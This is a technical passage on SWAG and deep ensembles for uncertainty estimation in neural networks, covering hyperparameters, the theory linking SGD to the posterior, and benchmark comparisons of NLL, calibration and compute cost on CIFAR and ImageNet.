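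On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues started from fully trained networks, ran ten more epochs and recorded the weights four times per epoch.

#### Learning rate

The learning rate matters most because larger steps carry the weights further from their average, which widens the Gaussian. A wider Gaussian lets SWAG differ more from SWA. Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging the predictions of nearby networks and averaging their weights give the same result to first order, because deviations on either side of the mean cancel. The remaining difference is proportional to the variance of the weights. At a very low learning rate, SWAG therefore reduces to SWA with more computation, and at a very high one it averages the predictions of poor networks.

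For SWA, Izmailov and colleagues got the best results from a learning rate between the highest and lowest rates of the ordinary schedule. Maddox and colleagues reused these rates on CIFAR. They say SWAG has an advantage over temperature scaling because it needs no validation images, but they also advise choosing the learning rate by its NLL on a validation set. Later users have followed this advice. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which classifies sleep stages, tuned the rate for each network, choosing 0.001 for one and 0.0003 for the other. It also raised the rate gradually over five blocks of training before recording any weights, so the jump to the new rate did not enter the covariance.

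To separate the width of the Gaussian from the learning rate, Maddox and colleagues multiplied the covariance by various constants for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Factors below 1 gave a lower NLL than 1, and 0.25 and 0.5 did best. This gives the factor of 1/2 some experimental support in addition to the double-counting argument, though only from one network on one dataset.

#### Rank

The evidence for R = 20 is limited. Maddox and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, let the rank grow by one each epoch up to 140, and compared the result with a fixed rank of 20. With 30 samples, both reached the accuracy of SWA. However, accuracy is a poor test of R because SWAG is meant to improve the predicted probabilities. A more useful comparison is with the diagonal version, which has no low-rank term. Adding the rank-20 term lowered the mean NLL in five of the six combinations of network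 and CIFAR dataset, all except WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

A small rank is plausible because SGD moves the weights mostly along a few directions. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, followed 2,500 weights of a small network trained on handwritten digits for ten epochs. Apart from one direction in which the weights drifted steadily, 35 directions held more than 90% of the variance. Outside image classification, *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) tried several ranks on predicted particle paths and found no simple effect. It suggests computing the variance along each direction and choosing the smallest rank that covers most of it.

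#### Number of samples

For the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that about three samples were enough to match the NLL of SWA, and that accuracy stabilized at about 30. A single draw does worse than the SWA network because, like the copies, it lies at the edge of the region. Only averaging the predictions of several draws makes up for this. The random error of the average shrinks with the number of samples S as 1/√S, so going from 30 samples to the 200 that Jordahn and colleagues used cuts it by a factor of 2.6.

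#### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers compute both statistics from the current batch. At test time, they use running averages collected during training. These averages do not match a newly drawn set of weights, because new weights change the inputs to the layers. SWA therefore makes one extra pass through the training images to recompute the statistics for the averaged network, and SWAG needs such a pass for each of its S draws.

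Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG with and without the batch-norm update passes on two independently trained WideResNets on CIFAR-100, and the NLL was clearly better with them. Leaving them out is an easy mistake that makes SWAG look worse than it is. The passes also take most of the computation at prediction time. With 30 samples on CIFAR, they take 30 × 50,000 = 1.5 million image evaluations, five times as many as predicting the 10,000 test images with all 30 networks. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training images for each draw. Jordahn and colleagues did not need the passes because they used a form of normalisation that treats each image separately.

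#### Variants and failures

Implementations also differ in the covariance. Jordahn and colleagues measure deviations from the mean of the last R copies instead of the running mean. In the example this gives a low-rank variance of 0.067 instead of 0.047, because a running mean always includes the newest copy and so lies closer to it. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) describes SWAG with only the diagonal term, without the factor of one half. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, SWAG lowered the ECE of a WRN-28-10 from 0.020 to 0.010 but raised that of a 164-layer ResNet from 0.031 to 0.049. The paper reports no repeated runs, so either change could be partly due to the seed.

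On very small training sets, the SWAG fit can fail to converge. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) repeated regression experiments 50 times on each of five datasets. With 30 training examples, between 58% and 88% of the SWAG runs converged, and with 200 examples at least 94% did. The paper's SWAG scores include only the runs that converged, which overstates the method's performance where failures are common. CIFAR has 50,000 training images, far more than these small training sets.

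### Why SGD might sample from the posterior

The argument that SWAG's Gaussian approximates the posterior comes from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017). SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. After enough steps, the weights follow a fixed distribution, called the stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues studied when this distribution equals the posterior.

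One weight is enough to see the idea. Let its best value be 0 and its loss ½Hθ², where H is the curvature. Each step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient Hθ plus noise. The noise comes from using a batch of B images and has variance C/B. In the steady state, the variance v of the weight is the same before and after a step:

v = (1 − ηH)² v + η² C/B

For small η, this gives v ≈ ηC/(2BH). The posterior for the same weight, with N training images, has variance 1/(NH). The two variances are equal when η = 2B/(NC), so at that learning rate SGD would produce posterior samples without extra computation.

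A real network has d weights but a single learning rate for all of them. The best compromise is to replace C with its average over the weights, which gives η = 2Bd/(N tr C), where tr C is the sum of the noise variances. Momentum, which carries part of each SGD step over into the next, changes the scale of the distribution but not its shape.

The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance does not change as the weights move, that the steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction near the minimum.

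Even when all four hold, the shape of the distribution can be wrong. The variance ηC/(2BH) shrinks with the curvature H, as the posterior variance does, only if the noise C is equal in all directions. When the model is correct and the data are plentiful, C equals H, so the two cancel and the variance is η/(2B) in every direction. Mandt and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the gradients with the inverse of the noise covariance. On a linear regression for wine quality, this reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is zero for a perfect match, from 18.7 to 0.7. Another fix is to average the weights over each pass through the data, which under favourable conditions yields about one posterior sample per pass. SWAG does neither, since it takes unscaled steps and records only the weights at the end of each epoch.

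### Where the theory fails

Maddox and colleagues found that the theory does not hold for their own networks. They computed the ideal learning rate for two networks on CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 (an older convolutional design) and a 164-layer ResNet. The lowest values were between 1 and 3, about ten times too large, since practical rates are 0.1 or 0.01. The likely reason is that the formula counts every weight in d, while the gradient noise acts in few directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, found noise covariances whose rank was as low as 1% of their dimension. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing d with the number of noisy directions, which would lower the predicted rate.

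The assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped also failed. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are all positive at the bottom of a bowl. For the trained ResNet, the largest was 3,580 and the smallest was −272, so the loss still curved downwards in at least one direction. In the method's favour, the total gradient noise stayed nearly constant during the constant-rate phase, which is some reason to keep the rate fixed while recording.

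Other work casts doubt on whether SGD reaches a stationary distribution. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) continued training five standard networks, already trained on ImageNet, for another ten epochs, the same length as SWAG's ImageNet runs. The weights moved at a nearly constant speed and kept getting farther from where they started. If the weights never settle into a stationary distribution, the width of SWAG's Gaussian depends on how long SWAG collects weights as well as on the learning rate.

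The most damaging evidence concerns the shape of the distribution that SWAG fits. A posterior is wide where the loss is flat, because many values of the weights fit the data about equally well there, but Feng and Tu found that SGD's weights vary most in the steepest directions. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of that result to artefacts of measuring directions from a short run, but they also found too little movement in flat directions. Their explanation is that SGD uses each image exactly once per epoch, so the gradient noise adds up to zero over the epoch. Little else moves the weights in a flat direction, so they are almost back where they started at the end of the epoch, when SWAG records them.

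Maddox and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They plotted the loss of the 164-layer ResNet along the main directions of SWAG's covariance and found that it was wide where SWAG's variance was large. However, they plotted only directions in which SGD had moved a lot, and they did not quantify the fit. Kühn and Rosenow examined 5,000 directions, but in LeNet, a small and old network. Neither result establishes how well SWAG's covariance fits the loss surface of a WideResNet.

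In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for a weaker link between SGD and the posterior. They don't assume that the loss is bowl-shaped, and they model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. Under this model, SGD locally samples a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power. The derivation assumes large batches and a steady state. Even if it is right, the power varies with the shape of the loss, and a Gaussian fitted to the samples may not have the same width as the posterior.

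SWAG has no reliable theory behind it, so the evidence for it is its scores on test images. The learning rate in effect sets how uncertain the predictions are, so choosing it on validation images is similar to fitting a temperature.

### One basin only

SWAG fits a Gaussian around a single solution, the SWA average. Izmailov and colleagues found that this average lies in the same basin as the ordinary SGD solution, but in a flatter part of it. SWAG's samples are all drawn from around this average, so they vary only as much as networks within one basin do, which is much less than independently trained networks.

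SWAG's description is incomplete even within one basin. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions, because SGD moves in a tiny part of the weight space. Its symmetric Gaussian also cannot match the asymmetry of basins. Along the line between the SGD and SWA solutions, Izmailov and colleagues found a wide, flat region of low loss on one side and a steep rise close to the SGD solution on the other. Any Gaussian wide enough to cover the flat region also places some samples where the loss is high. Tuning the learning rate can balance the two errors, but covering a second basin takes another training run from a new random start.

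## How the two baselines compare with Bayesian methods

A deep ensemble covers several basins of the loss and needs a full training run for each, while SWAG covers one basin in a single run. Maddox and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, a 164-layer ResNet that normalises the inputs of each convolution instead of its outputs.

| Predictor | Training runs | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|
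| One ordinary network | 1 | 0.9465 |
| Three ordinary networks | 3 | 0.6922 |
| One SWAG model | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Five ordinary networks | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Three SWAG models | 3 | 0.6178 |

One SWAG model had a lower NLL than an ensemble of three networks and came close to an ensemble of five, with a fifth of the training that five networks need. Linear interpolation between the two ensembles' scores suggests that one SWAG model matches about four and a half networks. Three SWAG models together did better than five networks.

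SWAG's lead over the three-network ensemble did not extend to accuracy. The ensemble classified 82.1% of the test images correctly, SWAG 79.9% and one ordinary network 78.5%. Most of SWAG's gain therefore came from better probabilities, which PreResNet-164 needed because it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.101. Temperature scaling also corrects poor calibration, and applying it to the SWA network gave an NLL of 0.677, better than that of the three-network ensemble. Maddox and colleagues report no temperature-scaled ensembles, so their comparison probably favours SWAG. They also give no spread for the ensembles, so it is hard to tell how reliable the gap of 0.012 between SWAG and five networks is.

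SWAG is also much slower at prediction time because it needs the batch-normalisation passes and runs 30 sampled networks on every test image, while the ensemble runs five. Maddox and colleagues recommend it when training time is limited but prediction time is not, for example in segmenting large medical images.

### SWAG against other methods that train once

SWAG became a standard baseline mainly because it did well against other Bayesian methods that need only one trained network. These are the mean NLLs on CIFAR-100 over three runs:

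| Method | PreResNet-164 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.947 | 0.796 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.788 | 0.769 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with SWA | no usable result | 0.650 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.698 | 0.678 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.677 | 0.613 |
| SWAG | 0.660 | 0.608 |

SWAG clearly beat stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, on both networks, and it beat the Laplace approximation by a wide margin. Its lead over temperature scaling was small. On PreResNet-164 the gap was 0.018, about one standard deviation of the temperature-scaled scores.

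SWAG did less well with other networks. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, its NLL was 0.112, worse than plain SWA's 0.108. For VGG-16, Maddox and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the SGD checkpoints to which they had fitted SWAG's Gaussian. The averaged predictions had a lower NLL than SWAG on both CIFAR-10 (0.188 against 0.202) and CIFAR-100 (0.898 against 0.948).

SWAG had its clearest advantage when the test images came from a different source. Maddox and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but different photographs. The ordinary network had an NLL of 1.131, SWA with temperature scaling 0.971 and SWAG 0.871. A temperature fitted to CIFAR-10 images corrects too little on STL-10, where the network is far more overconfident.

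### Counting in networks

An NLL gap of 0.03 can be large for one network and dataset and trivial for another. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed a common unit, the number of independently trained networks that would match a method's score. For a method m that averages k samples, the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is

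DEE_m(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL_DE(l) ≥ CLL_m(k) }

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the average log-likelihood after temperature scaling, and higher is better. CLL_m(k) is the method's mean score, and CLL_DE(l) is the mean score of a deep ensemble with l networks. Ensembles come only in whole sizes, so Ashukha and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines to allow fractional values of l. They get lower and upper bounds on the DEE by shifting the ensemble's curve up or down by one standard deviation and reading off l again.

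For example, a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 0.935, an ensemble of five scored 0.823 and an ensemble of ten scored 0.805, with the sign flipped so that lower is better. One rival method scored 0.830 with 50 samples, slightly worse than five networks, which gives it a DEE of 4.2. Variational inference scored 0.920 with 50 samples, for a DEE of 1.2.

The curve for deep ensembles has to extend until it matches the performance of the best rival method, which takes many networks. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, 1,024 in all, and 50 on ImageNet. They kept the published settings of the rival methods where they could, including rank 20 for SWAG. They trained the ordinary CIFAR networks for longer, 300 or 400 epochs, because they found that the usual schedules left them underfitted. Their ensembles are therefore a stronger baseline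 than those in many papers.

With 100 samples on CIFAR-100, the DEEs were:

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-110 | PreResNet-164 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical SGLD | 28.2 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 26.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | 5.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Variational inference | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
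| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | not tested | not tested | 1.5 |

The top three methods each collect networks from one long training run while the learning rate rises and falls in cycles. A snapshot ensemble keeps one network per cycle of 40 epochs. Cyclical SGLD keeps three per cycle of 50 epochs and adds noise to the updates. Fast geometric ensembling uses cycles of only two or four epochs, so its networks stay close together.

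On CIFAR-10, 100 SWAG samples performed as well as a deep ensemble of 2.0 to 4.6 networks. Across both datasets, the range was 2.0 to 6.0 networks, while dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational inference never exceeded 2.6. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that SWAG and fast geometric ensembling outperform these three because they use a set of networks from the loss basin and so fit its shape more closely.

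SWAG gains little from more samples once they cover the single basin they all come from. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, five samples were equivalent to a deep ensemble of 2.1 networks, ten to 2.6, fifty to 3.6 and a hundred to 3.8. In six of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset, five independent networks did better than 100 SWAG samples, with a twentieth of the network evaluations at test time.

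These figures also give a second, lower estimate for the network that Maddox and colleagues used. Their 30 SWAG samples matched about 4.5 networks, whereas the DEE for 30 samples is between 2.6 and 3.6. Temperature scaling probably explains part of the difference because it helps an overconfident ensemble more than it helps SWAG. SWAG was again less accurate than the ensemble. With 100 SWAG samples, PreResNet-164 misclassified 19.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images, against 17.5% for five networks and 21.4% for one. SWAG is worth almost four networks by log-likelihood but fewer than two by error rate, if the ensemble's error is linear in 1/M, where M is the number of networks.

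#### Training time and prediction time

The DEE doesn't include training or prediction time. Collecting a hundred snapshots takes 4,000 epochs. That is enough to train 13 PreResNet-164 networks for 300 epochs each, but on CIFAR-100 the snapshots performed as well as an ensemble of 6.3. For VGG-16, 4,000 epochs are enough to train ten networks, and the snapshots performed as well as 26.8. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that collect checkpoints needed on average between a fifth and half as many training epochs as a deep ensemble of equal quality. They also used far more networks at test time, so predictions took up to 25 times as much computation.

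#### Limits of the measure

A method can have a high deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) because the ensemble it is compared with is weak. For the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots appeared to match 100 independent networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect that those networks were undertrained even on the longer schedule.

Large DEEs are also unreliable because the ensemble's NLL curve flattens as networks are added. On the 1/M curve that fits the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, a fourth network lowers the NLL by 0.015, but a twenty-first lowers it by only 0.0004. A small change in a method's score can therefore move its DEE from 20 to 25, while the same change would barely move a DEE near 3.

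There is less evidence for SWAG on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet comparison, in which, with 50 samples, snapshot ensembles had a DEE of 4.2, fast geometric ensembles 1.5 and the Laplace approximation 1.0. Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG on ImageNet with a 152-layer ResNet, and its NLL of 0.8205 was only slightly better than the 0.8226 of SWA with temperature scaling. They did not test a deep ensemble on ImageNet.

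### An ensemble of SWAG models

Combining SWAG with independent random starts seems likely to improve on either alone, and Wilson and Izmailov proposed this combination in 2020 as MultiSWAG. The method trains K networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, draws samples from all K Gaussians and averages the predictions with equal weight. Its approximate posterior is a mixture of K Gaussians, whereas a deep ensemble's consists of K point masses. The three SWAG models in the CIFAR-100 comparison were a small MultiSWAG ensemble.

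Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea with ensembles of 1 to 20 networks, drawn from their pools of 30. These are their results for a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-100, with the log-likelihoods converted to NLL:

| Networks | Deep ensemble: NLL | MultiSWAG: NLL | Deep ensemble: ECE | MultiSWAG: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
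| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

SWAG lowers the NLL of a single network by 0.062 and raises that of a 20-network ensemble by 0.017. The two methods have equal NLL at about five networks. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary ensemble of 20 had the lower NLL with both architectures. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked five methods on each of five tasks, including predicting the sentiment of film reviews and the energy of molecules. By log-likelihood, SWAG had the best average rank for a single network (1.4) and the ordinary network had the worst (4.6). With 20 networks, the deep ensemble had the best average rank (2.2) and SWAG's was 3.1.

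Poor calibration probably explains why MultiSWAG's probabilities were worse than the deep ensemble's at 20 networks, since its accuracy was slightly higher, 79.4% against 79.2%. Jordahn and colleagues tuned SWAG's learning rate so that each network gave good probabilities by itself. Averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. This fits the ECE column, where MultiSWAG's error grows with every network added after the first.

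Drawing more samples did not help MultiSWAG, because its scores had stopped improving by 200 samples in total. Weighting the networks unequally did not help either, because the weights fitted on validation images were almost exactly equal. Shrinking every Gaussian by a common factor did help in nearly every case tested. On CIFAR-10, a partly shrunken MultiSWAG beat both the full version and the deep ensemble at five and ten networks, though the advantage faded as the ensemble grew. Temperature scaling of the finished ensemble might also recover some of the loss, but the comparison doesn't include it.

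SWAG also moves each network to the SWA average before adding Gaussian spread, so Jordahn and colleagues tested ensembles of SWA networks without the Gaussians. On CIFAR-100, these scored 0.754 with 20 networks, almost the same as the deep ensemble and better than MultiSWAG. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-16-4, they scored 0.134, against 0.139 for the deep ensemble and 0.143 for MultiSWAG. So for large ensembles, the Gaussian hurts performance, and any gain comes from weight averaging.

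MultiSWAG was slightly better at recognising out-of-distribution images, as measured by AUROC when Jordahn and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 networks images from SVHN and CIFAR-10. With 10 or 20 networks, ensembles of Bayesian networks kept a very small lead over deep ensembles but scored worse on ordinary test images. The best Bayesian method depended on the dataset and the architecture.

The small gain takes much more storage and computation. With a rank of 100, each SWAG model stores about 102 copies of the network, so 20 models store about 2,040, compared with 20 for the deep ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues chose the learning rate by running SWAG at 21 rates for each network. For the WRN-16-4, each run took 100 epochs, the same as the original training, so the search for one SWAG model used enough computation to train another 21 networks. A smaller search would use less, but anyone who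 tunes SWAG should count the tuning runs when comparing computation.

#### How much one SWAG model is worth

The scores of Jordahn and colleagues give another estimate of how many networks one SWAG model replaces. Interpolating between their ensemble sizes gives about 1.5 networks for the WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-100, 1.9 for the same network on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. These figures are not strict DEEs because they use no temperature scaling. Two of them are just below the range of 2.0 to 6.0 that Ashukha and colleagues found, and the third is within it. The claim that SWAG matches five networks is true in some settings but far off in others.

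Monte Carlo dropout also did better than its low DEE suggests. On CIFAR-100, dropout gave a single WRN-16-4 an NLL of 0.942, compared with 0.960 for SWAG, and on CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal at 0.181 and 0.180. Tuning may explain the discrepancy with its DEE, since Jordahn and colleagues searched over dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.5 for this network, while Ashukha and colleagues used a fixed rate of 0.3 for their WideResNet. A recent variational method called IVON (improved variational online Newton) also beat SWAG on CIFAR-100, with 0.953, but on CIFAR-10 with the larger WRN-28-10, its NLL of 0.225 was worse than the ordinary network's 0.215. By 2025, SWAG was no longer clearly ahead of the other methods that train a single network, so comparisons with it should include a tuned dropout network.

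### Shifted and realistic data

Most of these scores come from test images that resemble the training images. In the best-known comparison on shifted data, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested a small set of popular methods and found that deep ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference worst. Many such tests create the shift artificially, by corrupting the images or leaving out part of the training data.

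Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, used distribution shifts that occur in practice. Their six datasets came from WILDS, a collection in which the test data come from different places, times or users than the training data. Three of the tasks are image classification, two are text classification, and one is estimating the wealth of African regions from satellite images, scored separately on urban and rural areas. The networks, which included ResNets, a DenseNet and transformers, started from pretrained weights in every task except the wealth estimates. The researchers trained each Bayesian method both as a single model and as an ensemble.

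Ensembles of Bayesian networks generally had significantly better accuracy and calibration than the single models. The exception was fine-tuning large language models on the text tasks, where ensembles did not give the usual gain. One possible reason is that all members of a fine-tuned ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, which can keep them in one basin. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the image networks also started from pretrained weights. On the text tasks, last-layer variational inference was far more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG was among the best calibrated.

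They also measured the direction of miscalibration with a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value:

sECE = Σ (images in bin / N) × (accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin)

A negative signed ECE means that the model is mostly overconfident. In the earlier example of 1,000 images in two bins, the ordinary ECE was 0.03 and the signed ECE is −0.018. The signed ECE can be near zero for a badly calibrated model if its errors cancel. Seligmann and colleagues report both versions. In a test of MultiSWAG, a positive value would confirm that the ensemble has become underconfident.

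CAMELYON17, one of the datasets considered, turned out to be a poor test of uncertainty because much of the drop in performance on its shifted images came from the networks' batch normalisation rather than from the new images themselves. Batch normalisation also complicates SWAG, so researchers who compare SWAG with an ensemble on shifted data should state how they handled those layers.

### Comparison with the true posterior

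None of these scores measures how closely a method approximates the posterior, so Seligmann and colleagues compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples that Pavel Izmailov and colleagues published in 2021. Modern methods that fit a single basin came closer to the samples' predictions than deep ensembles did, and ensembles of these methods came closer still.

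The methods rank differently on test scores than on closeness to the posterior. Deep ensembles beat SWAG, variational inference and the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, although their predictions are further from the posterior's. A deep ensemble is therefore a strong benchmark for NLL but a poor approximation of the posterior.

Jordahn and colleagues cite later work that questions whether the chains that produced these samples explored the whole posterior. If the chains did not, methods that fit one basin would look closer to the true posterior than they are.

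### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble beats its own members but dispute that it offers anything beyond a larger single network of equal performance. Their evidence covers better uncertainty on unfamiliar data and greater robustness to shifted data, the two benefits people usually credit to disagreement between members.

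To study uncertainty, they split an ensemble's total into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a predictive distribution p by U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For M networks with average prediction p̄,

U(p̄) = average of U over the networks + variance of their predictions

where the variance adds up the variances for each class. Suppose three networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.287 is the members' own average uncertainty and 0.213 is disagreement. The disagreement term also equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score beats that of its average member.

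Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members gives a warning about unfamiliar images beyond the members' own uncertainty. They used ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As others had found, the networks disagreed more on shifted images. But at any given level of the members' own uncertainty, they disagreed about equally on familiar and shifted images, with differences of a few percentage points at most. The extra disagreement came from the individual networks being less certain. In the same study, exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem did give extra variance on unfamiliar data, which is another sign that an ensemble's members are not posterior samples.

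Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. For each image, they measured how much each approach improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as expected for two ensembles of matched quality. The ensemble and the larger network thus largely improved predictions on the same images.

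The robustness argument relies on the fact that when the errors of many single networks on ordinary test images are plotted against their errors on shifted ones, the points lie close to a line. Abe and colleagues call a network effectively robust only if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts. They plotted 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks together with their ensembles, and the ensembles fell on the same line, including those that mixed different architectures. The coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks differed by at most 1%. The results for NLL and Brier score were the same, although the relationship for NLL was less linear.

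#### Replies to the objection

Even Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they admit that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. An ensemble also needs no new architecture.

An ensemble can also have better probabilities than a single network of the same accuracy before recalibration. On CIFAR-10, Jordahn and colleagues found that an ensemble of two WRN-16-4 networks and a single, much larger WRN-28-10 were both 94.7% accurate, but the ensemble had an NLL of 0.175 and an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.215 and 0.033 for the single network. Temperature scaling would probably close much of that gap. This example doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, because they matched their ensemble and larger network on Brier score, a stricter condition than accuracy.

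Larger networks can also be ensembled. In the same experiments, an ensemble of five WRN-28-10 networks lowered the NLL from 0.215 to 0.134. The objection would weaken the case for ensembles as a baseline only if ever larger single networks kept matching them, and Abe and colleagues did not test whether this holds for the largest networks.

The shifted datasets are also limited because CIFAR-10.1, the corrupted images and CINIC-10, which takes its pictures from ImageNet, all contain the same classes as CIFAR-10. They don't test how a network handles images that belong to none of those classes, such as photographs of house numbers. On such images, Fort and colleagues found far more disagreement between independent networks than between samples from one basin, but they did not control for the uncertainty of the individual networks. It is still unclear whether disagreement helps detect unfamiliar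 classes when the confidence of one good network is already available.

A benchmark that includes a deep ensemble of five small networks should also include one larger network with about the same total number of weights or the same training compute. There is little reason to use a new method that beats the ensemble but loses to the larger network.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods are designed to give the benefit of an ensemble without storing or training separate networks. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and each extra member adds only 1,024. Five members therefore need hardly more memory than one network, although an image must still pass through the network once per member. MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output)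 trains one network to classify several images at once, then feeds it copies of the same image at test time and averages the outputs.

Abe and colleagues tested the robustness of BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout. All three fell on the same line as single networks, as deep ensembles did. This does not show how these methods compare with a deep ensemble, because a method can lie on the line with a much worse score.

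The members of a BatchEnsemble share nearly all their weights, so they have far less room to differ than networks trained from separate starts. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) scores of Ashukha and colleagues suggest that this may limit performance, since methods confined to one basin stopped improving at the equivalent of a handful of independent networks, however many samples they drew. Beating BatchEnsemble therefore doesn't show that a new method can beat five independent networks, and a paper that leaves those out to save computation omits the harder baseline.

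## Putting the methods on equal terms

A comparison that includes five independent networks can still favour either method, depending on how much computation its designers give each one, how carefully they tune it, whether they correct its temperature and which score they report. They make these choices before drawing any seeds, and some of the choices change the NLL on CIFAR-100 by more than 0.05.

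### Three budgets

Matching two methods on training time, prediction time or storage usually leaves them unequal on the other two. The values below are for five ordinary networks and one SWAG model that uses the settings of Maddox and colleagues, rank 20 with 30 samples.

| Cost | Five networks | One SWAG model |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 | 1, or up to 2 if the recording phase is extra |
| Stored copies of the weights | 5 | about 22 |
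| Passes per test image | 5 | 30 |
| Passes through the training images for batch normalisation | 0 | 30 |

A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights of four bytes each, so the five networks take 0.7 gigabytes and the SWAG model takes 3.2. A user can also draw the 30 networks in advance and store them with their batch-normalisation statistics. This requires storage for 30 sets of weights, but the passes through the training images then happen only once, before any prediction.

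With equal training, whether SWAG or a deep ensemble does better depends on how long SWAG records weights. For their WRN-16-4, Jordahn and colleagues recorded for as long as the original training, so one SWAG model took as much training as an ensemble of two networks. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had a clearly lower NLL. They trained their WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs and recorded for only 25. On CIFAR-10, that SWAG model reached an NLL of 0.146, better than the 0.161 of a two-network ensemble, with little more than half the training.

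Equal computation at test time favours the ensemble, because five SWAG samples usually perform like an ensemble of far fewer than five independent networks. Equal storage puts SWAG at a greater disadvantage, because the space needed for five copies of the weights limits its low-rank covariance term to rank 3.

Ashukha and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of forward passes. They did not compare training times, since faster training techniques would soon make such a comparison obsolete. Maddox and colleagues counted training runs. Each choice suits some users. Someone who trains once and classifies millions of images should count passes, while someone who retrains every week to make a few thousand predictions should count epochs. A paper that reports all three measures lets either reader decide.

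For users short of memory, Jordahn and colleagues suggest applying a Laplace approximation to the last layer only and leaving all the other weights fixed. The memory this saves depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the last layer of a WRN-16-4 has 2,570 weights, and their full covariance matrix has 6.6 million entries. With 100 classes, the layer has 25,700 weights and the matrix has 660 million entries, more than 200 times the number of weights in the whole network. A diagonal covariance avoids this problem, and the researchers used one instead for their WRN-28-10.

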